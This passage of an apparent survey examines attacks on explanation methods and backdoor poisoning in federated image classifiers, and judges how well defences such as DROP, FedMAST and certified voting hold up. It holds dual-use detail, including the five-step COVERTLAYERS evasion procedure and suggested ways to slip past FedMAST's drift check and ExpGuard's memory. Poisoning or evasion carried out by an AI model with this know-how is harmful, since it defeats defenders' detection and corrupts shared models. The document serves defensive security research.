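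The theorem shows that a manipulated classifier exists, but not that an attacker can find one by training an ordinary network. Anders and colleagues therefore trained image classifiers to produce heatmaps in the shape of the number 42. This worked on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and accuracy changed by only about 0.2%.

Ordinary modelling choices can also change explanations. *Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation* (2026) reports that changing how a model measures distances between data points can produce different explanations even when performance is similar.

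### Attacks on single models

*Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (Heo, Joo and Moon, 2019) gives the attacker a model's weights, training data and control over further training, which is much the same access as a FedAvg client has. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019), the attacker alters the image and leaves the model unchanged. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) considers a company that deploys a biased classifier and lets auditors query it. Both LIME and SHAP query a model on artificial inputs, which the company's classifier can recognise and treat differently from real ones.

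| Study | What the attacker needs | What the attack achieved | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heo and colleagues | Model weights and training data | Moved Grad-CAM heatmaps to the image border for 82–97% of 10,000 ImageNet images | Accuracy fell by 0.7 to 1.9 points |
| Dombrowski and colleagues | Access to the model's gradients and control of the image | Produced a chosen heatmap, for each of six explanation methods | Barely visible changes to the image; no predicted class changed |
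| Slack and colleagues | Control of the classifier and a sample of realistic data | Removed race or gender from first place for 91–100% of records under LIME and 84–100% under SHAP | No predictions changed in the LIME attack; 9–25% changed in the SHAP attack |

Hiding the bias from SHAP was therefore harder than hiding it from LIME. Heo and colleagues tried to swap the explanations for two classes, elephants and fire engines. The swap worked well on one network, partly on a second and hardly at all on a third.

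A changed heatmap might mean that the model now relies on different pixels. Heo and colleagues checked this for one manipulated model by removing pixels in order of importance. The original heatmap still identified the pixels that mattered, while the manipulated heatmap did worse than a random order, so the new explanation was false. A server could run the same check on a suspicious client's model, though this would take more computation. But a classifier like the one Slack and colleagues built might evade the check, because an image with missing pixels also looks artificial.

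Not all of these attacks carry over to federated learning. A client can't alter reference images that the server chooses, so the attack by Dombrowski and colleagues mainly threatens people who rely on explanations of the finished model. The company in the study by Slack and colleagues can deploy any program, whereas a FedAvg client can submit only weights for an agreed network. A network might learn to recognise artificial inputs, but that study used a separate classifier to do it.

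### Smoothing, projection and using several methods

Dombrowski and colleagues trace their attack to sharp bends in the network's output. Many networks use the ReLU function, which returns zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so a tiny change to an image can change the gradient a lot. They therefore compute the explanation on a copy of the network that replaces ReLU with a smooth version,

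$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\big(1+e^{\beta x}\big).$$

If a neuron's input moves from −0.01 to 0.01, its slope under ReLU jumps from 0 to 1. Under softplus with $\beta = 1$, the slope only rises from 0.4975 to 0.5025. The researchers prove that the gradient explanations of two images with the same output can differ by at most an amount proportional to $\beta$.

Smoothing recovered the original heatmaps from manipulated images. An attacker who knew about the smoothing could still manipulate the smoothed explanation, but this was substantially harder. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, protected about as well but typically needs 10 to 50 copies.

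Smoothing also helps against an attacker who changes the model. Heo and colleagues could still produce a convincing false SmoothGrad heatmap, but this reduced the model's top-5 accuracy by around 10%, compared with about 1% for their attacks on other methods. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose correct class is among the model's five highest-ranked predictions.

Anders and colleagues propose keeping only the part of an explanation that lies along directions in which real data vary. In the example with two equal features, the data vary only along (1, 1), so the explanations (1, 0) and (0, 1) both become (0.5, 0.5). These projected explanations were also considerably harder to manipulate when the attacker targeted them directly. The right directions are hard to find, however. The researchers estimated them from the training data, which a federated server doesn't have. For CIFAR-10,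 this took about 48 hours on four GPUs. A server could use public data instead, but an attacker might exploit any errors in the estimate.

Comparing several explanation methods can expose an attack on one of them. Heo and colleagues attacked a ResNet50 network to move its Grad-CAM heatmaps to the border. The attack succeeded on 97.3% of images under Grad-CAM but only 0.8% under layer-wise relevance propagation. Slack and colleagues found that classifiers designed to fool LIME did not fool SHAP.

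But agreement between methods doesn't prove that an explanation is sound. Another of Heo and colleagues' attacks, which targeted Grad-CAM on a VGG19 network, fooled it on 81% of images and also fooled relevance propagation on 66%. Anders and colleagues fooled three gradient-based methods with a single model. A defender gains more from comparing methods that work differently, such as one that uses gradients and one that only queries the model, though an attacker who expects both could try to fool both.

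### Recoloured images in a federation

*Accuracy is Not Enough* (Riya, Hoque and colleagues, 2025) shows that malicious clients can shift a shared model's heatmaps by changing only the colours of their training images. The clients keep the correct labels and choose colour changes that alter the heatmap but not the predicted class. Training otherwise follows FedAvg.

The experiments used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Animals-10 (28,000 pictures of ten kinds of animal) and about 3,000 outdoor pictures for fire detection. The table shows how much the most important pixels in the clean and attacked models' Grad-CAM heatmaps overlap after 50 rounds.

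| Dataset | 10% of clients malicious | 30% malicious | 50% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 66.3% | 41.2% | 35.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.2% | 41.4% | 40.7% |
| Animals-10 | 69.8% | 47.5% | 39.6% |
| Fire | 70.9% | 49.8% | 41.3% |

Between 95% and 99% of predictions stayed the same. The paper's abstract describes this as accuracy "above 96%", but that can't be right, since the CIFAR-10 model was only 70.2% accurate without an attack. The attack also reduced the overlap between heatmaps to about 35%, which the abstract understates as a reduction of up to 35%.

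The effect is still hard to judge because the study doesn't compare two honestly trained models with different random starts, whose heatmaps would also differ somewhat. The reported overlap with no malicious clients is exactly 100%, which suggests that the researchers compared the clean model with itself. The overlap falls as the share of attackers rises, so the attack probably has an effect, but some of the difference at 10% may be ordinary variation.

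It's also unclear whether the new heatmaps are false. Training on recoloured images could teach the model to rely on different parts of a picture, and the heatmaps would then correctly show a change for the worse. A pixel-removal test like Heo and colleagues' could settle this.

Robust aggregation helped somewhat. In one comparison, the overlap was 41.3% with FedAvg, but 59.0% with the median, 58.2% with the trimmed mean and 57.7% with FLTrust. Switching explanation methods is unlikely to solve the problem, because the attack also disturbed plain gradients and two related methods. Riya and colleagues suggest that a server could monitor heatmaps on held-out images from round to round, but leave such defences to future work.

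### Clients that report false explanations

In some systems, clients explain their own models. *Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes xFedAlign, which aims to give users consistent explanations across clients. Each client distils its model into a small surrogate and computes the surrogate's average attributions for each class. It keeps the largest attributions (128 of 784 pixels on MNIST), adds noise and sends the result to the server. The server takes the median for each pixel, and the clients adjust their surrogates towards this shared explanation.

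A malicious client can submit false attributions. In the experiments, attackers exaggerated the importance of chosen pixels regardless of their data. The table gives the resulting change in the 128 most important pixels on MNIST. The four alternatives include plain FedAvg and a system that averages clients' attributions.

| Malicious clients | Four alternatives | xFedAlign |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8–1.6% | 0.0% |
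| 20% | 38.3% | 1.6% |
| 30% | 38.3% | 21.1% |
| 40% | 38.3% | 38.3% |

xFedAlign resists a few dishonest clients because it uses the median. Suppose five honest clients give a pixel attributions of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, and three attackers all report 1. The average is 0.39, but the median is 0.045. That is still higher than the honest median of 0.03, which may be enough to move the pixel into the top 128. As the attackers' share grows, they can push the median to the edge of the honest range and eventually beyond it.

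The comparison with the other methods is less convincing. Plain FedAvg doesn't share explanations, so a false report should have no effect on it, yet its results are identical to those of the system that averages clients' attributions. The experiments also used eight clients, but none of the four percentages corresponds to a whole number of clients. Wasif and colleagues leave adaptive attackers to future work.

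xFedAlign also combines the median with secure aggregation. The server can't calculate a median from the clients' combined total, so a real system would need a more elaborate protocol or would have to let the server see each client's report.

### Deceiving a server that computes its own explanations

With SHERPA and RAB²-DEF, the server computes the attributions itself. To deceive the server, a client would need a harmful model with normal attributions on its reference inputs. Neither Riya and colleagues nor Wasif and colleagues tested this.

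The single-model attacks suggest that a client may be able to disguise a harmful model by manipulating its explanations. The client can train its model towards a chosen explanation, and can tell roughly what normal attributions look like from the global model it has just received. Keeping the reference inputs secret might not help much, since Heo and colleagues' false heatmaps also appeared on images that the attacker had not used for training. The server inspects each model before averaging, so only the harmful behaviour has to survive averaging, not the disguise. However, a client that scales up its update to preserve that behaviour may find it harder to keep its attributions normal.

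The colour attack, by contrast, is designed to make heatmaps abnormal, so a server that compares clients' explanations might detect these attackers more easily, at least while they are a small minority.

### What explanations can reveal about private data

Like predictions, explanations reveal nothing new to a server that already has a client's weights. The risk is greater when explanations go to users who can only query the finished model, or to a server that can't see individual clients' weights because of secure aggregation.

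Explanations can reveal much more than predictions. A digit classifier returns ten probabilities for an image, but a heatmap for one class contains 784 numbers. In a linear model, the gradient of the score with respect to the input is the weight vector, so a single gradient explanation reveals every weight. A single explanation doesn't reveal every weight of a deep network, but each one still adds information about the model.

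An explanation can also help with membership inference if it reveals how confident the model is. For a two-class logistic model with weights $w$ and predicted probability $p$, the gradient of the probability is

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x} = p(1-p)\,w.$$

At $p = 0.7$ this is $0.21w$, and at $p = 0.99$ it is about $0.01w$. An attacker could therefore infer the model's confidence from the size of the explanation, even if the system hides the probabilities. Explaining the raw score instead, as is usual, removes this signal in a linear model. Rescaling every heatmap to the same total would also hide it. Even with these steps, the pattern of a deep network's heatmap may still reveal something about membership.

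Wasif and colleagues describe a membership attack that combines a model's predictions with its explanations, but their reported results come from an attack that uses only predictions, so they don't measure how much the explanations leak. The predictions-only attack barely worked on any of the systems, with a true-positive rate at most 1.5 percentage points above its false-positive rate.

The researchers acknowledge that the list of important features for each class could reveal which concepts are common in the clients' data. Adding noise limits this leakage, and they prove that enough noise provides differential privacy. However, the proof doesn't give a value of $\varepsilon$ for the noise they used, so it doesn't show how strong the protection was.

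### Sharing only the relevant pixels

Attributions can also limit what clients share. In *FedXDS*, Hoefler, Mueller and Samek note that clients with non-IID data learn better if they can train on some of one another's data. After a few rounds of FedAvg, each client computes attributions for its own images. It keeps the most relevant pixels, sets the rest to zero, adds noise and sends the images to the server with their labels. Every client then trains on the shared images as well as its own data.

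With ten clients and $\alpha = 0.1$ on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy from 72.9% with FedAvg to 83.5%. In that test, clients removed 70% of the pixels, chosen by relevance propagation. Choosing them with integrated gradients, which averages gradients between a baseline and the input, gave only 75.9%. Stronger protection lowered accuracy slightly, to 81.9% when clients removed 85% of the pixels and to 80.1% with more noise ($\varepsilon = 5$ instead of $\varepsilon = 20$).

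Hoefler and colleagues tested two attacks on the shared images. One used a model trained on those images to infer membership, and the other trained a network to reconstruct the originals. Both were less successful against images with pixels removed than against complete images with the same $\varepsilon$. But for the membership attack, they report only the share of training records it found, without a false-alarm rate.

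The formal guarantee is weaker than the usual form of differential privacy. It limits how well an attacker can distinguish two images $x$ and $x'$, but the limit loosens with the distance between them:

$$\Pr[A(x) \in U] \le e^{\varepsilon \|x-x'\|_2}\,\Pr[A(x') \in U] + \delta,$$

where $A$ is the masking and noise, and $U$ is any set of possible outputs. If two CIFAR-10 images differ by 0.1 in each of their 3,072 numbers, the distance is about 5.5. At $\varepsilon = 20$, the factor is then about $10^{48}$, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing.

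The proof also has a gap. It relies on masking never increasing the distance between two images, but shows this only for images with the same mask. FedXDS gives each image its own mask. For example, the two-pixel images (0.90, 0.90) and (0.90, 0.91) are 0.01 apart. If the client keeps only the first pixel of the first image and the second pixel of the second, they become (0.90, 0) and (0, 0.91), which are 1.28 apart. The amount of noise in the proof doesn't cover such a change.

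Even if the guarantee held, it would apply only to the shared images. Clients still upload their weights, as in FedAvg, so the images are an additional source of leakage, though FedXDS leaks less than sharing complete noisy images. Removing irrelevant pixels helps most when the private details are in the background. In a medical scan or a portrait, the pixels that matter most for the prediction may also be the most private.

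## How well have these defences been tested against attackers who know them?

These defences have hardly been tested against attackers who know them. Of the seven main defences, only FedMAST has faced an attack that its researchers built specifically against it, and that attack failed to hide the signals it was meant to hide. Most of the other results come from attacks designed for something else. Whether a defence succeeds can also depend on ordinary training settings.

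### What a fair test requires

A fair test requires stating what the attacker knows. Security researchers usually assume that attackers know how a defence works and lack only secrets that the defender can easily change, such as a random seed. This is reasonable here because anyone can read the papers that describe these defences.

The attack should also target the whole defence. DROP, for example, clusters the clients' weights, keeps penalty scores and then distils. A client that wants to get a backdoor past all three has to stay in the larger cluster, avoid collecting points and plant a backdoor that survives distillation. It could extend Bagdasaryan and colleagues' constrain-and-scale attack and train its model $w$ to minimise

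$$L_{\text{task}}(w) + L_{\text{backdoor}}(w) + \sum_k \lambda_k D_k(w),$$

where $D_k$ measures how badly the model does against the $k$-th part of the defence and $\lambda_k$ is the weight the attacker gives to that part. Testing one attack that evades clustering and another that survives distillation doesn't show what happens when an attacker combines them.

A defence's worst result matters most. Roux and colleagues argue that a server can't know in advance which attack it will face, so the best defence is the one that loses the least accuracy under the attack that works best against it. Researchers can measure this only for the attacks they have tried, so a new attack can lower a defence's score but never raise it. The worst round matters too, since training might stop at any round. Syros and colleagues found that the backdoor's success under FLIP and FLAME fluctuated widely from round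 to round, so a figure from one round could make either defence look better than it is.

A failed attack is also no evidence that a defence works if the attack would have failed without it. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is a standardised set of tests for backdoor attacks and defences. It includes an attack that splits the trigger among several clients. With no defence, this attack succeeded 0.2% of the time on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters divided by writer, so any defence would appear to stop it in that test.

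Dao and colleagues also found errors in published attack code. The official code for A3FL, a backdoor attack that keeps adjusting its trigger, allowed pixel values that no real image can have, and the attack became much weaker once they fixed this. The code for another attack, 3DFed, contained a faulty copy of the DeepSight defence, which made DeepSight look worse at detecting attackers than it is.

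### Adapting to the model or to the defence

Papers use "adaptive" both for attacks that adjust to the model or data and for attacks that adjust to the defence. A3FL repeatedly optimises its trigger against the current global model and altered versions of it. Syros and colleagues describe as adaptive both Neurotoxin, which fits the backdoor to the model's weights, and Chameleon, which fits it to clean images. None of the three attacks takes account of what a particular defence measures, so each would run the same way if the server switched defences.

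Adapting to the model can still make an attack much stronger, but Dao and colleagues found that the benefit of Neurotoxin and Chameleon depended on whether the malicious clients shared one dataset. When each client had its own data, they changed different weights, and training by honest clients could undo those changes more easily.

Alharbi and colleagues tried to stop attackers from adapting to the model. Their server doesn't send the new global model to clients it has flagged, so those clients can't update their triggers against it. However, a client that doesn't receive the model can tell that it has been caught. In another version, the server sends flagged clients the new model with added noise, whose total length is only about 0.0001. An attacker could probably optimise a trigger on this noisy model almost as well as on the real one. Malicious clients could also compare the models they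 receive, and any difference would reveal that the server had flagged at least one of them. The threat model allows clients to collude, but they don't compare models in any of the five attacks tested.

### What each defence has faced

The table gives the strongest relevant attack from each defence's own experiments.

| Defence | Attack | What the attacker knows | Data | Clients | Aimed at this defence? |
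|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpGuard | Disguised false predictions | Every honest client's predictions | IID | 20, of which 9 malicious | Partly: it evades outlier checks in general |
| DROP | Neurotoxin, Chameleon | Its own clients and the global model | IID | 50 to 150, 20% malicious | No |
| Robust Knowledge Distillation | ADBA, a backdoor built to survive distillation | Its own clients and the global model | $\alpha=0.5$ | 30, 20–60% malicious | Partly: it targets distillation but not the filter |
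| SHERPA | Random labels | Its own data | Skew not varied | 10 or 20 in most reported tests, up to 80% malicious | No |
| RAB²-DEF | Backdoor with a small fixed trigger | Its own clients and the global model | Some clients skewed | Total not reported here; apparently 5 malicious | No |
| FedLP | Copying a model from several rounds of logits | The public inputs and the clients' logits | IID | 10, all honest (the server is the attacker) | No |
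| FedMAST | COVERTLAYERS | The detection method, but not the server's stored history or current thresholds | $\alpha=0.9$ | 100, with 10 per round | Yes |

Subramanian and colleagues built COVERTLAYERS to get past FedMAST, which looks for unusual patterns in the size, direction and layers of an update. The attacker proceeds as follows:

1. It trains stand-ins for honest models, to learn what an honest update looks like.
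2. It swaps layers between models to find the ones that carry the backdoor.
3. It blends those layers with honest ones, and adds noise to the other layers so that the change looks less concentrated.
4. It turns the whole update towards the honest average and gives it a typical length.
5. If the backdoor becomes too weak, it relaxes the disguise in stages.

FedMAST rejected every malicious update, and the backdoor succeeded 0.95% of the time over the last 100 rounds. The backdoor succeeded 26% of the time against FLAME and almost always against Multi-Krum and plain averaging.

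This is a better test than the other defences have had, but the attack was poor at evading detection. Each of FedMAST's three main checks alone flagged at least 99.5% of the malicious updates. An older attack called LGA, which copies the direction of honest updates layer by layer, came closer to success even though it wasn't designed for FedMAST. The three main checks flagged at most 1.8% of its updates. A fourth check, which tracks slow changes in the structure of each client's updates, flagged 89%. Removing that check raised LGA's success rate from 1.2% to 24.1%.

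A stronger test would therefore combine LGA with an attempt to evade the fourth check. That check keeps a running average in which each new score has a weight of 0.3, and it never flags a client whose average is below 0.5. A client that always scores 2 ends up with an average of 2, but if it alternates between 2 and −2, its average settles between about −0.35 and 0.35, which is too low for the check to flag. Subramanian and colleagues leave attacks on this check to future work, so it is unknown whether a backdoor could survive if the client alternated its scores this way.

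ExpGuard's memory may have a similar weakness. The disguised attacks involve no planning across rounds. Suppose an honest client gets an outlier score of $h$ in each of ten rounds, so its final weight is proportional to $e^{-10h}$. An attacker who can see the honest predictions could submit their average for nine rounds, for a score near zero, and attack only in the tenth. If its score in that round is $D$, its final weight is proportional to $e^{-D}$, so it would outweigh an honest client if $D$ is less than $10h$. Because the server restarted its model in every round, the last round's predictions would matter most.

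The attacker that Wan and colleagues describe doesn't know that the client is using a defence, and FedLP hasn't been tested against a server that tries to undo its noise. The noise affects only one class per round. If a client's average logits for three classes were (1.0, 1.1, 0.9) in the last round and are (1.1, 2.2, 1.0) in this one, the server could guess that the client added about 1 to the second class and subtract it. The guess would be less reliable early in training, when the averages also change for other reasons.

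SHERPA and RAB²-DEF have not faced clients that manipulate their own explanations, although attacks on single models suggest that this is possible.

### How training settings change the verdict

Syros and colleagues tested the same defences on CIFAR-10 with two sets of training settings. In both, 20% of clients were malicious, poisoned images equalled 2.5% of their clean data, and clients made two passes over their data per round. The table gives the attack success rate.

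| Defence | Learning rate 0.01, batches of 64 | Learning rate 0.05, batches of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6% | 92.1% |
| FLIP | 73.4% | 11.2% |
| FLARE | 75.8% | 58.3% |
| FLAME | 96.8% | 91.3% |
| DROP | 1.1% | 1.3% |

FLIP could look like a fairly good defence in a paper that used only the settings on the right. Some of the difference may be chance, because FLIP's results vary so much between rounds. But changing the settings also made other defences look better on EMNIST, where the attack's success under FLARE fell from 84.5% to 27.5%.

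Syros and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much malicious updates stand out, which depends on batch size and the number of local training passes as well as the learning rate. Large batches make updates less variable, and with them the attack worked at every learning rate they tried, but with small batches it needed a very low one. Malicious and honest models remain similar after two or five passes, but after ten or twenty, each model fits its own client's data more closely and averaging dilutes the backdoor.

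DROP succeeded in all ten configurations with IID data, which is good evidence that it doesn't depend on one lucky choice of configuration. But an attacker who knew about DROP would look for the settings in which DROP does worst, rather than those in which an undefended model is most vulnerable. Malicious clients can also ignore the server's instructions and choose their own learning rate.

Long running times partly explain why papers test so few settings. One run took about 30 minutes with DROPlet, 2 hours with DROP and up to 57 hours with FLIP, so Syros and colleagues left out some of FLIP's tests.

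### What happens when the tests are standardised

Dao and colleagues tested several attacks and defences under the same conditions, with 10% of clients malicious and CIFAR-10 data divided at $\alpha=0.5$. They started the attacks after the model had converged. In the repeated attack, which lasted 300 rounds, malicious clients poisoned the model whenever the server happened to select them. In the single-round attack, they all took part in one round and scaled up their updates. The table gives success rates for a backdoor with a fixed trigger. Averages cover the last 30 rounds of the attack.

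| Defence | Repeated attack, average | Repeated attack, peak | Single-round attack, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 58.2% | 70.5% | 99.4% |
| Median | 59.5% | 90.9% | 49.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 94.6% | 0.8% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 20.2% | 75.8% |
| FoolsGold | 86.5% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| Robust learning rate | 11.3% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Norm clipping | 48.9% | 59.4% | 0.0% |

Krum looks like one of the best defences against the repeated attack and one of the worst against the single-round attack. The trimmed mean shows the opposite pattern. The trimmed mean removes scaled-up updates because they are outliers, but Krum tends to select them because they lie close to one another. Under the robust learning rate, which reverses changes that too few clients agree on, the backdoor's average success rate is low in both attacks, but it peaked at 100%.

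The trimmed mean and FoolsGold even appear to help the repeated attack. The server's learning rate, which sets how far each round moves the global model, may be part of the reason. Dao and colleagues found that a higher rate makes a backdoor take hold faster and fade faster afterwards. After the attack stopped, the backdoor stayed above 50% success for 263 rounds under plain averaging but only 20 under the trimmed mean, which would fit a difference in learning rate between the two.

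The strongest attack, IBA, trains a generator to produce its triggers. It succeeded 100% of the time against all six anomaly detectors, including Indicator, which caught 99.3% of the malicious updates. Optimised triggers of this kind fooled the CIFAR-10 model up to 60% of the time before the attackers poisoned it. These triggers are therefore partly adversarial examples, so excluding malicious clients can't fully stop them.

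Dao and colleagues conclude that A3FL and IBA defeat every detector, but Indicator held A3FL to 17.2%. This result is less impressive because only 12.9% of the clients Indicator flagged were malicious. In rounds with at least one attacker, about 15% of participants would be malicious on average, so flagging everyone would have been about as precise.

These comparisons are fairer than comparing figures from separate papers, but they don't test the defences against attackers who know them. Dao and colleagues assume that attackers don't know how the server combines updates. Their results don't include any of the seven defences in the table above, and DROP and RAB²-DEF would break the benchmark's rule that the server has no clean data.

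### How many clients could an attacker control?

How well a defence works can depend as much on the share of malicious clients as on the training settings. In Syros and colleagues' tests on EMNIST, the backdoor's success rate against Multi-Krum was 1.0% when 20% of clients were malicious and 99.3% when 40% were. Against FLAME, it rose from 2.5% to 89.5%.

Such shares of compromised clients are plausible in a small consortium, where one hospital out of five is already 20%, but much less plausible for an app. Even the 10% that Dao and colleagues use would mean compromising about 8,300 of the 83,293 clients in their Reddit dataset, and about 66,000 clients in their largest dataset.

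An attacker who controls a small share of clients also has fewer chances to act. If the server picks 100 of the 83,293 Reddit clients per round and 8 are malicious, one of them takes part in about one round in 104. If 10% are malicious, about ten take part in every round. An attacker with so few opportunities has a strong reason to scale up its update, and simple norm clipping stopped the scaled attack on CIFAR-10 completely. Clipping takes little computation and may therefore provide much of the protection a very large federation needs. A small consortium needs a defence against attackers who can take part repeatedly and don't need to scale up their updates.

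### Would combining distillation with explanation checks help?

A backdoor that leaves no trace on clean inputs can pass an explanation check, but it usually won't survive distillation on clean inputs. A backdoor designed to survive distillation has to affect the model's outputs on those inputs, which might also change the model's explanations. To evade both defences, an attacker would need an effect strong enough for the student to learn but too weak for the server to detect.

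Nobody seems to have directly tested a defence that combines distillation and explanations against an attacker who knows about both. Such an attacker may have plenty of room to evade it. Wang and Zhao passed a backdoor to student models through very slight biases in the teacher's outputs, and an attacker could also train the model to keep its explanations normal.

The experiments on FedMAST give some indirect evidence that combining checks helps, because the combination stopped attacks that one kind of check would have missed. LGA evaded the three main checks but not the fourth, and 3DFed evaded only the fourth. Subramanian and colleagues also designed one check around pairs of measurements, on the theory that hiding one would expose the other. Removing that check lowered the share of malicious updates caught from 99% to 92% against one attack, but the backdoor's success rate rose only from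 1.5% to 1.8%.

The miss rates of two checks can be multiplied only if their errors are independent. In that case, two checks that each miss 20% of attacks together miss 4%. An attacker who knows both checks will look for attacks that both miss, so the errors will not be independent.

### What certified defences guarantee

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can change a prediction. The proof holds even if the attacker knows the defence, so evaluators don't have to guess the best attack.

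Voting gives a simple example. Suppose a server divides 100 clients into 20 fixed groups of five, trains a separate model for each group, and lets the models vote. A malicious client can corrupt only its own group's model. If the honest result for an image would be 15 votes for "plane" and 5 for "horse", four malicious clients can change it to 11 and 9 at worst, so the answer is certain to stay the same. In general, the guarantee holds for fewer than

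$$\frac{n_1 - n_2}{2}$$

malicious clients, where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the votes for the top two classes. Five attackers could force a tie here. If 20 of the 100 clients were malicious, they could be spread across all 20 groups, and the guarantee would be worthless. Each model also learns from only five clients, which lowers accuracy, especially with non-IID data.

Other certified defences, such as CRFL, add random noise to the global model's weights. CRFL also limits the length of the weight vector. Suppose a model with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on every weight gives the same answer at least 99% of the time. That answer is then certain to remain the most common one if an attacker moves the weight vector by less than about $2.33\sigma$. At $\sigma = 0.01$, the limit is 0.023. If ten clients take part and the server clips each update to a length of 1, one malicious client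 can shift the average by up to 0.2, almost nine times the limit. Covering that shift would require much more noise, which would probably ruin many networks. A full proof must also account for how later rounds of training change the shift.

A guarantee against poisoning doesn't cover every way to fool a model. In the voting example, malicious clients can change only their own groups' votes by poisoning, but an adversarial trigger like IBA's could still fool models trained only by honest clients.
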